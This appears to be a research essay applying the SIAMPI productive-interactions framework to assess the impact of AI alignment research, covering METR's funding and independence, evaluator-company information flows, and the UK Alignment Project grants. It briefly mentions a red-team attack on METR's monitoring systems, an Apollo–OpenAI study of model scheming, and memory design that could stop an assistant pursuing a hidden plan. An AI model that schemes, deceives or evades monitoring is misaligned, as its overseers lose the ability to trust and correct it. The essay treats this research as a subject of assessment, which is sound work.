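METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. Donors fund most of its work, and in August 2026 it announced that they had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. METR's founder, Barnes, said in an earlier post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers. It now refuses any donation made by AI company employees or at their direction.

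METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, for both general research and model evaluations. In SIAMPI's terms, this contribution in kind is a financial interaction. It can be substantial, as the $400,000 in credits for a single investigation shows. A company could put pressure on METR by withdrawing it, but because METR has donations, it could probably cope with losing credits more easily than with losing access to unreleased models.

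By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in established industries. Payment could support more evaluators than donors are willing to fund, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the client. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

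METR's record offers some evidence of independence. It publicly rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports and continued to receive access. It also publishes the terms of its work, including those that make it look less independent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

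The same report contains the best evidence that METR was not fully independent. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement about which redactions to oppose. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main findings. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but a researcher with no relationships to protect might have tried to strengthen them instead.

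One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true when the report appeared in May, but it may have become less true by the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised to admit evaluators and had few credible ones to choose from. The companies still choose their evaluators and can end the arrangements, which gives them power like that of the funders in Dutch health research.

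### Conversations, shared offices and private reports

A few first-hand accounts describe how outside researchers and company staff exchange information. METR wrote that a staff member at Anthropic had initiated the attack on its monitoring systems, separately from the formal risk assessment. It also credited OpenAI's employees with answering questions and collecting data during the Hugging Face investigation. Von Arx said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

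Most of these accounts describe information that goes from the company to the evaluator. A good model evaluation needs that information, but societal impact requires information to go the other way, from the research to the people who build the models. The private reports that METR wrote for each company in its risk assessment and conversations in a shared office could both have influenced those people. But none of the accounts identifies an engineer who changed a training run because of a conversation with METR, so there is very little evidence about this channel, though it may well be important.

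METR's confidentiality rules help to explain why. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says METR's policy covers unreleased models, relationships with AI companies and work on public policy. For the most sensitive work, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. These rules protect the access METR needs, but they also mean that some of its staff could not give an assessor a full list of METR's contacts.

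A joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025 left a much clearer record. It tested whether OpenAI's training methods could prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They published a paper together, so an assessor can confirm that they worked together and read the results without interviewing anyone. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes further joint work and a new project in which six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. This suggests that OpenAI valued the collaboration, much as a second contract would. It doesn't show that OpenAI used the 2025 result to train a model it released, which an assessor could establish only by learning what OpenAI changed in its training afterwards and why.

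The new project also has a rule that would make an assessor's work harder. Zvi quotes Apollo as saying that it may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against mistaken or careless remarks, but it gives the company some control over the kind of testimony SIAMPI relied on.

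Employees may also have personal reasons to stay silent. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this description, and outsiders can't tell which side is right. But an employee who had heard of the dismissals might refuse to tell an assessor about an informal conversation with METR, particularly if it had led to a change.

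## The Alignment Project's research grants

The Alignment Project is a fund for alignment research led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Several AI companies have contributed to it. SIAMPI classes research grants as financial interactions, so the fund is a way to see how much an assessor can learn from funding. Most of the work is also recent enough that an assessor could try the method before the results are known. Neither the institute nor the fund's backers use SIAMPI's categories, so applying them here is an interpretation.

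### From £15 million to £27 million

The institute launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic was among the first backers. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* reported that Anthropic would also provide computing. This was a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

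OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, along with an Australian government institute and several smaller funders. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the new total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The announcements give no cash figure for Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon.

The fund's two research goals are to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges the topics, which include computational complexity, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Geoffrey Irving, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, is the institute's chief scientist. The fund's seven outside advisers include the computer scientists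 Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. The fund has rules on conflicts of interest, and nothing published shows that he had a say in this award. An assessor should still record the connection, because LawZero didn't need the grant to get in touch with the fund.

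The UK AI Security Institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Projects in the first round could last up to two years, so many of their results are probably still to come.

### What a payment reveals

Contributing to a shared fund is weaker evidence of earlier contact between funder and researchers than paying for a particular study. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution shows that it had dealt with the institute, but not that it had ever spoken to the mathematicians and economists who received the grants.

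OpenAI also gave up any role in choosing the projects. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This helps protect the researchers' independence, but it also means the payment is not evidence that OpenAI wanted any particular project's results.

The company's stated reasons support the same conclusion. It wanted outside teams to explore ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans, including work that would matter if today's main methods stop working. OpenAI was therefore paying partly for research it might never use. It may also have wanted the publicity of appearing in a government announcement about public trust in AI, and an assessor can't tell from the payment how much that mattered.

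Even paying for a specific project does not count as using the research. The European Commission paid for the Dutch work on breast cancer protocols, but it does not treat patients, so its grant was weak evidence that doctors would want the method.

Researchers funded by the Alignment Project own what they develop, but the fund gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can license it to others, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This licence permits use but doesn't show that anyone has used the research. To show societal impact, an assessor would need to find, for example, that the research led an AI company to change how it trains a model or a government to change a safety test.

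Computing credits are even harder to interpret, because the researchers are using Amazon's product. They may need to ask Amazon's staff for technical help, which would be a direct interaction, but nobody at Amazon has to look at their findings. Some research groups, like METR, accept credits but not money, so an assessor should record contributions in kind separately from cash.

### Users and philanthropists

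Whether a contribution is a sign that the research will be used depends on what the backer does. Some of the fund's backers train AI models or advise governments on them, while others only fund research.

| Backers | Could they apply the results? | What their support suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes, when they train, test or sell models | Interest in the field, and possibly in using some of the results |
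| The British, Canadian and Australian AI institutes | Yes, in model evaluations and advice to governments | Interest in the field, with a public duty to act on some results |
| UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Canadian research organisation CIFAR | Mostly through other research they support | A judgement that the research is worth doing |
| Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and other philanthropic funders | No | A judgement that the research matters to society |
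| Sympatico Ventures and other investors | Only through companies they invest in | A hope that some of the work will become a business |

The categories overlap a little. ARIA, for instance, expected the fund to complement its programme on mathematical assurances for AI, so researchers in that programme might build on the results.

For an assessor who wants to predict whether research will be used, funding from an AI company is a more promising sign than funding from a foundation. If a project finds a better way to detect deception, Anthropic could try it on its next model. Schmidt Sciences has no model to try it on, so it could only pay for more research or encourage a company to take an interest.

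Philanthropic funding can be a better sign that research serves the public than funding from the research's users. Suppose a team wants to find out whether a popular training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. A company that relies on the method could use the answer but might not want to fund the study, whereas a foundation has less to lose. An assessor who gave more credit for funding from users would therefore favour research that users find convenient, a problem also seen in Dutch health research.

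The UK institute funds research, helps applicants improve their proposals, and can use the results in its own work. It also has much closer contact with researchers than the other backers do. It assigned each shortlisted proposal an expert, called a research sponsor, who worked with the applicant for several weeks, and funded teams typically have monthly calls with their sponsors. The institute is therefore probably the most likely early user of many projects. But it also reviews the final reports on research it helped to plan, so an assessor should look for a second opinion on how useful the results were.

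A list of which backer funded which project would be more informative than the £27 million total. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* let each funder score full applications by its own criteria. If a company had used its criteria to pick three theoretical projects, that would be evidence that it was interested in them. A further grant from the company after the results came out would be stronger evidence.

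### Two questions for an economics project

De Jong and colleagues proposed a way to use productive interactions before research starts. Reviewers would ask how well applicants can describe the network of interactions their work needs, and how adequate their plans are for building and using those relationships.

The Alignment Project already asked for something similar. One of its five criteria, all of which applicants had to pass, was whether a proposal was "actionable". This included how researchers would share findings with key stakeholders or apply them in practice, and how the work fitted the needs of industry or regulators. However, the first-stage form in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* had no separate field for the intended users. It asked for collaborators, deliverables, a budget and a description of the problem, so applicants had to describe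 any users in other fields. The criterion also mainly covered what happens to findings, whereas De Jong and colleagues' questions cover contacts during the research too.

One funded project is a good test of the two questions because it is theoretical and its users are remote. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design and information design to AI. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people with different aims to a desired outcome. For example, an auction can be designed so that bidders do best by offering what an item is worth to them. Information design is the study of who should learn what.

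The economists are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers and what it deliberately forgets. As a hypothetical example, an assistant that forgets every conversation would be less able to pursue a hidden plan for weeks, but it would also be less helpful to someone who returns to the same task each day. The theory might show when the added safety is worth the lost helpfulness.

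The institute's public summary names the intended users as policymakers and AI developers. That is a start on the first question, but neither group is likely to take a result straight from an economics paper. The project would probably need at least these contacts:

| Contact | What it would contribute | In the public summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who experiment on AI agents | A test of whether real systems behave as the theory predicts | No |
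| Staff who design memory features at an AI company | Knowledge of what a system can really forget, and what customers would accept | Only as "AI developers" |
| Officials who write rules for AI | Knowledge of which requirements a regulator could check | Only as "policymakers" |

The experimenters matter most at first. A rule about forgetting may not work if a system keeps notes in a file that the theory ignores, and an experiment could reveal this before anyone tries to persuade a company to adopt the rule. As in nanoscience, the first people to use the work may be other researchers.

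On the second question, the summary describes no plan for making these contacts. But it is a short announcement, and the full proposal may well contain a plan, since the economists worked on their theory of change (an account of how the research should lead to the intended effect) with the institute before they got the grant. An adequate plan would name a group willing to run an experiment and bring in someone who builds memory features while the economists can still change their assumptions. It would also specify who will answer developers' questions after the grant ends, because the forensic software needed a decade of such help and the fund does not guarantee money beyond the original project.

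Reviewers can reasonably ask applicants with a theoretical project who would use the result next and what that person would need to pass it on, but they shouldn't demand a complete chain of contacts. De Jong and colleagues found that the end users of basic research are often unknown at the start, so an applicant who names a user five steps away is probably guessing.

### Applicants without contacts

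One objection is that these questions favour people who already know staff at AI companies. A former MATS fellow whose friends work at Anthropic can name the team that would use her results and perhaps get a letter of support from it, while a complexity theorist with a better idea may not know the team exists. De Jong and colleagues' cases strengthen the objection, because reviewers who look for the conditions that helped the forensic software succeed could end up rewarding applicants for their friendships.

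This would be especially damaging for the Alignment Project, which invited people who had never considered alignment. Many of them have no contacts in the field, and the fund wanted them because they would bring different ideas.

A proposal can, however, describe a contact that doesn't exist yet. The complexity theorist could write that she needs someone to test her method on a large model and doesn't know whom to ask. The institute could then introduce her to its own researchers, one of the fund's advisers or someone at a company that backs the fund. Such an introduction might have given the protocol researcher in the Netherlands the link to the medical profession that he lacked.

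The reply is convincing only if reviewers don't mark her down for the gap. With more than 800 applications for 101 shortlist places, a reviewer would be tempted to prefer a proposal that already has a partner. It would be fairer to ask about contacts after shortlisting, when each applicant has a sponsor to help. The sponsors have no vote on the final decision, so an applicant can admit a weakness to one without directly harming her chances. Even then, an existing network could decide whether a proposal is funded, since 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals got no grant.

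An introduction also doesn't guarantee that a company will use the research. Its staff may be too busy for a second meeting, or may like the idea but have no authority to change the product. Someone outside the industry may not know enough about how companies work to describe the contacts she needs, so a sponsor may have to help with the first question as well as the second.

The fund could test whether applicants' answers to the questions predict whether their work gets used. It could record each shortlisted applicant's answers, note which contacts already existed and which the institute supplied, and ask two or three years later who had used the work. It could also follow the 41 unsuccessful applicants, because some will have done the research with other money. Unlike the survey of Dutch climate projects, this would record the interactions before anyone knew the outcome. If projects with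 supplied contacts did about as well as those whose researchers already knew people at a company, funders would have less reason to prefer well-connected applicants.

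## What the cases share and where they differ

The SIAMPI team asked whether research needs productive interactions to have societal impact. Barker and colleagues concluded that such interactions produce impact but are "not a sine qua non". In some cases, researchers acted without any reciprocal action from stakeholders and still had an impact.

This conclusion depends on defining contact narrowly, as a two-way exchange. A company that used OpenAI's published RLHF code without telling anyone would be an exception under that definition, but not under a broader one that counts using published work as contact.

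An assessor can't safely infer impact from frequent contact, just as they can't rule it out because they find no meetings. Gulbrandsen and Tellmann (2024), in *Productive interactions without impact?*, followed a research group for six years as it tried to improve the oral health of elderly people. The group worked with stakeholders, developed products and publicised its research, but no decision in policy or practice followed.

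Gulbrandsen and Tellmann explained this mainly by who had the power to act. Policymakers and research funders had power but felt little urgency, partly because oral care is largely private and gets little political scrutiny. Health workers who saw elderly people every day did not consider oral health their job. Elderly people and their organisations cared about the problem but had little influence. National policymakers and health workers stayed away even when the group invited them, and nobody was clearly responsible for putting the research into practice.

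Barker and colleagues also found that a stakeholder's sense of urgency affects whether contact is productive. An assessor should therefore ask whether each person on a contact list wanted to act and was able to. In the oral health case, hardly anyone seems to have met both conditions.

Contact between researchers and users is evidence of a possible route from research to use, and it helps an assessor decide whom to interview. The assessor needs separate evidence that users changed their behaviour. For example, a calendar may show that an evaluator met an AI company's safety staff in March. To show that the meeting changed what the staff did, an assessor would need something like a revised test plan and the staff's reasons for revising it.

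### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. The tracks cover only interactions between researchers and the listed users, so general research grants don't count. The ratings are an interpretation and do not come from the original studies. "Strong" means a document, measurement or product supports the link independently of people's memories. "Moderate" means the accounts of those involved agree, or documents cover only part of the link. "Weak" means the evidence is one side's account or the timing of events.

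| Case | Users | Active tracks | Change in behaviour | Evidence that research contributed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer grass fires in Wales | Fire service, local teenagers | Direct | Crews responded differently and people set fewer fires | Strong: fire log and a comparison town | Effect of the marketing without patrols and arrests |
| Talks about mining in Argentina | Communities with opposing interests | Direct | They negotiated for the first time | Moderate: participants' accounts | Later changes in mining |
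| Recordings of early Spanish music | Record company | All three | It recorded unknown works | Strong: the discs contain the transcriptions | What it would have recorded alone |
| Forensic software | Spin-off company, then police and accountants | All three | The company built a product and police used it | Strong for the product, moderate for its use | Police officers' accounts |
| Unused method for cancer protocols | Quality institute, doctors | Direct | None shown | None | Whether the institute revised its procedures |
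| Faster analysis of brain images | Medical researchers | Direct, indirect | They adopted the tool | Strong: the software itself | Benefit to patients |
| Ambient Kitchen | Older people, charities | Direct, indirect | None shown | None | Use in real homes |
| Dutch health services research | Ministries, insurers, health workers | All three | Small policy adjustments | Moderate: interviews and reports | What ministries would have done anyway |
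| Converter circuits | Chip company | Direct, indirect | It produced and sold the design | Moderate: joint demonstrators | Effects on end users |
| Oral health of elderly people | Policymakers, health workers | Direct, indirect | None | None | Effects after the six years |
| RLHF in ChatGPT | OpenAI, then its customers | All three, job moves | OpenAI changed how it trained products | Strong: papers and announcements | Internal decisions, and when others would have done it |
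| MATS alumni in alignment jobs | Fellows, employers | Direct, job moves | Fellows entered the field | Weak: alumni's own accounts | What they would have done otherwise |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic, then other AI companies | All three | Anthropic adopted a pause pledge, then dropped it | Strong for Anthropic, weak for the others | Private talks, and whether the pledge ever delayed a model |
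| Alignment Project grants | AI companies, governments, other researchers | Direct, financial | None known yet | None yet | Most of the results |

Direct contact occurred in every case, including the four in which nobody has shown a change in behaviour, so it is weak evidence that research had an impact.

All five cases with contact on all three tracks led to a change. This fits Barker and colleagues' view that combining several kinds of interaction makes impact more likely. But the users may have paid, given computing credits or signed an agreement because they already intended to use the work.

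The strong ratings are based on a fire log, recordings, working software, published papers and company announcements. This evidence is valuable partly because nobody produced it to evaluate research. An assessor would often learn more by looking for such evidence early than by asking more people about their meetings.

### Selection by success

People studied most of these cases because the research had some effect. SIAMPI's team worked backwards from instances of impact, and de Jong's team chose its four computing projects partly because it could reconstruct them in enough detail. RLHF and METR's proposal are also well known because companies adopted them. There is rarely a public record of an alignment idea that a company heard about and ignored.

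A sample of successes can be misleading. Suppose that ten of 100 projects had an impact, and that nine of those ten had frequent contact with users.

If 50 of the 100 projects had frequent contact, the success rate was 18% with it (nine of 50) and 2% without it (one of 50). If 90 had frequent contact, the success rate was 10% with or without it. An assessor who studies only the ten successes will see frequent contact in nine of them in both situations.

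The oral health study is valuable because it documents a failure in detail, but one failure can't show how common such failures are. To find that out, researchers would have to choose projects before knowing their results and follow all of them.

### What is different about alignment research

SIAMPI's steps can still be used when research has few users. An assessor can list every company that trains the most capable AI models, but could not list every reader of a health report. Finding an unaffected company for comparison is harder, because AI companies read each other's papers and policies. If even one company refuses to take part, the assessor also loses a large share of the possible evidence.

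The method needs an addition because researchers and users overlap. Barker and colleagues noticed that people in architecture, law, medical research and biology are sometimes researchers and sometimes practitioners. They called the implications of such complications for assessment "a prime concern", but their three steps don't address them.

The overlap is greater in alignment research. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. One training programme connects AI companies with their outside evaluators and with the government body that runs the Alignment Project. The same person could be a fellow, an evaluator and a user of alignment research within a few years, so an assessor has to state who belonged to the research group at each date and record job moves separately from other contacts.

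The method fails where advice is given only in confidence. SIAMPI had gaps too, such as the missing stakeholders in Leiden, but more time and better contact details might have filled them. More interviews would not overcome non-disclosure agreements or employees' fear of losing their jobs. An assessor can only record the influence as unknown, which is different from recording no impact. AI companies could help by letting evaluators disclose, after an agreed period, what they advised and what the company did about it.

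If somebody later reverses a change, the assessor can add an end date. Harmful effects are much harder to deal with. De Jong's team acknowledged that what counts as a benefit depends on who is judging. For example, a politician may want research to create jobs, while an entrepreneur uses the same knowledge to cut them.

Barker and colleagues recommended that assessments consider unintended impacts, so an assessor of RLHF can at least list possible harms alongside the intended effects. But weighing them requires forecasts and value judgements, which interviews about contacts can't supply.

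### An adapted procedure

The six steps below are a new proposal that extends SIAMPI's three. Nobody has tested them.

1. Name the behaviour that should change. Before looking at any contacts, the assessor writes down who should do what differently, such as "the company tests every model for deception before using it internally". In basic research this may have to wait until a likely user appears, and the assessor then notes the date.
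2. List the contacts on the three tracks, with separate entries for job moves and advisory posts. An entry for a job move says what the person worked on before and after it. An entry for an advisory post says what powers it carries and which topics the adviser has to avoid.
3. Interview both sides independently. The interviewer asks users why they changed what they did before mentioning the research, and doesn't show either side the other's answers.
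4. Grade the evidence for each link as strong, moderate or weak. Good evidence that a company read a report does not make up for poor evidence that it acted on it.
5. Ask what would have happened otherwise. Users describe the alternatives they had, and the assessor looks for a similar organisation without the contact or for records from before it. For a job move, the assessor also asks whom the employer would have hired instead.
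6. Include research agendas with much contact and no uptake. The assessor picks them from a funder's full list of grants, because researchers asked for examples will tend to offer their successes.

The order of questions in the third step matters because if the interviewer suggests an explanation first, the interviewee's agreement isn't independent evidence for it. This problem may apply to the SIAMPI stakeholder that learnt only during the interview that research had influenced it.

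An assessor can also use the sixth step to record the obstructed interactions that Burghardt wanted to include. In the oral health case, these would be the invitations that policymakers and health workers did not take up. Recording them shows where the group's route to impact ended.

### The forensic software as an example

The forensic software is a good case for a complete entry because de Jong's team interviewed people on both sides and described ten years of contact.

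| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that should change | Police investigate large numbers of emails and files with the new software. Nobody had this aim when the research began, and the company approached police only between 2006 and 2008. |
| Contacts | Direct: the professor's part-time work at the company, then regular meetings. Indirect: scientific papers and web standards. Financial: an agreement on intellectual property. |
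| Job moves | Many of the research group's former students joined the company. De Jong's team gave no number or dates. |
| Advisory posts | The professor joined the company's scientific board after the product's launch in 2009. |
| Interviews | Researchers and stakeholders gave consistent accounts. |
| Link from research to product | Strong: joint papers, the agreement and the graduates the company hired |
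| Link from product to police work | Moderate: sales, but no published account from a police officer |
| Link from police work to public safety | No evidence: no figures on cases solved |
| What would have happened otherwise | The company would probably not have existed in this form. Police might have bought another firm's software. |
| Contact without uptake | The cancer protocol project, from the same university department |

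De Jong's team classed this project as a societal benefit, but the evidence in the entry weakens with each step away from the university. The four stakeholders Barker and colleagues interviewed for the Dutch computing case were a programme director at an electronics multinational, a representative of a non-profit computing service, someone connected with a small software developer, and a researcher at a medical centre. None was a police officer. One interview with a police customer would probably have added more than another with the professor.

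The entry also shows a weakness in the first step of the procedure. An assessor in 1998 could not have named police investigations as the intended change, because even the company had not thought of them. If the assessor had named a use in the building industry, the company's pilot project there would have looked like the main test, and the later success would have counted as an unexpected effect. Assessors therefore have to be able to revise the aim, but they also have to keep the old version on file so that nobody can rewrite the aim to match the result.

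An entry for METR's influence on Anthropic would list Christiano's trusteeship under advisory posts and record an end date for the pause pledge. The field for what would have happened without that influence would stay almost empty until someone interviewed the people who drafted the policy.

### Costs and biases

Interviews take a lot of time. If an assessor interviewed two researchers, two users and one person further along the chain for each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants, that would be 300 interviews. De Jong's team needed one to two hours for each interview, so these would take 300 to 600 hours, not including transcription and checking. A sample of 12 grants, half with reported uptake and half without, would need only 60 interviews.

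Existing records won't save much of this time. Barker and colleagues found that researchers generally keep data only on their traditional output, because that is what they have to account for. A funder could reduce the work by asking grant holders to note important contacts as they happen. Some organisations may think the effort is worthwhile, since the boards of both Dutch health institutes in SIAMPI decided to use the approach in their next evaluations.

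People also tend to remember events in ways that suit them. According to an analysis of the latest MATS alumni survey, alumni's claims about what the programme did for them are subjective. Someone who got a good job may credit the programme out of loyalty, or may credit their own talent and forget that a mentor introduced them to their employer. Christiano and his critics also had a stake in how people judged RLHF.

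Users may understate the influence of research. According to a summary by De Jong and colleagues, Tellmann and Magnussen interviewed 22 senior civil servants working on Norwegian welfare policy and concluded that policy staff, like academics, need to protect their autonomy. An official who wants to appear independent may play down how much a researcher affected a decision, and a manager at an AI company could have the same motive. Independent interviews can reveal where researchers and users disagree, but not a flattering story that both believe. Documents from the time of the decision are a better check.

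AI companies can refuse to be interviewed, and those that ignored an evaluator's warning will probably refuse more often than those that acted on the advice. The available interviews would then make alignment research look more influential than it is. An assessor should publish the number of refusals and include those cases in the total. A fund could also require companies to agree to later interviews as a condition of joining, though this would not ensure frank answers.

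A familiar problem with counting interactions is that researchers may seek contact mainly to have something to report. Some funders may already encourage this. According to de Jong and colleagues, the Dutch Research Council and ZonMw use the concept of productive interactions to explain to applicants what they mean by societal impact.

Grading evidence of changed behaviour would give researchers less reason to hold meetings that change nothing, but it could lead them to seek favourable testimony. If a written acknowledgement earns a strong rating, researchers will ask for one, and a company can write it with very little effort. The assessor should therefore ask which decision the acknowledgement refers to and compare the company's plans from before and after the contact.
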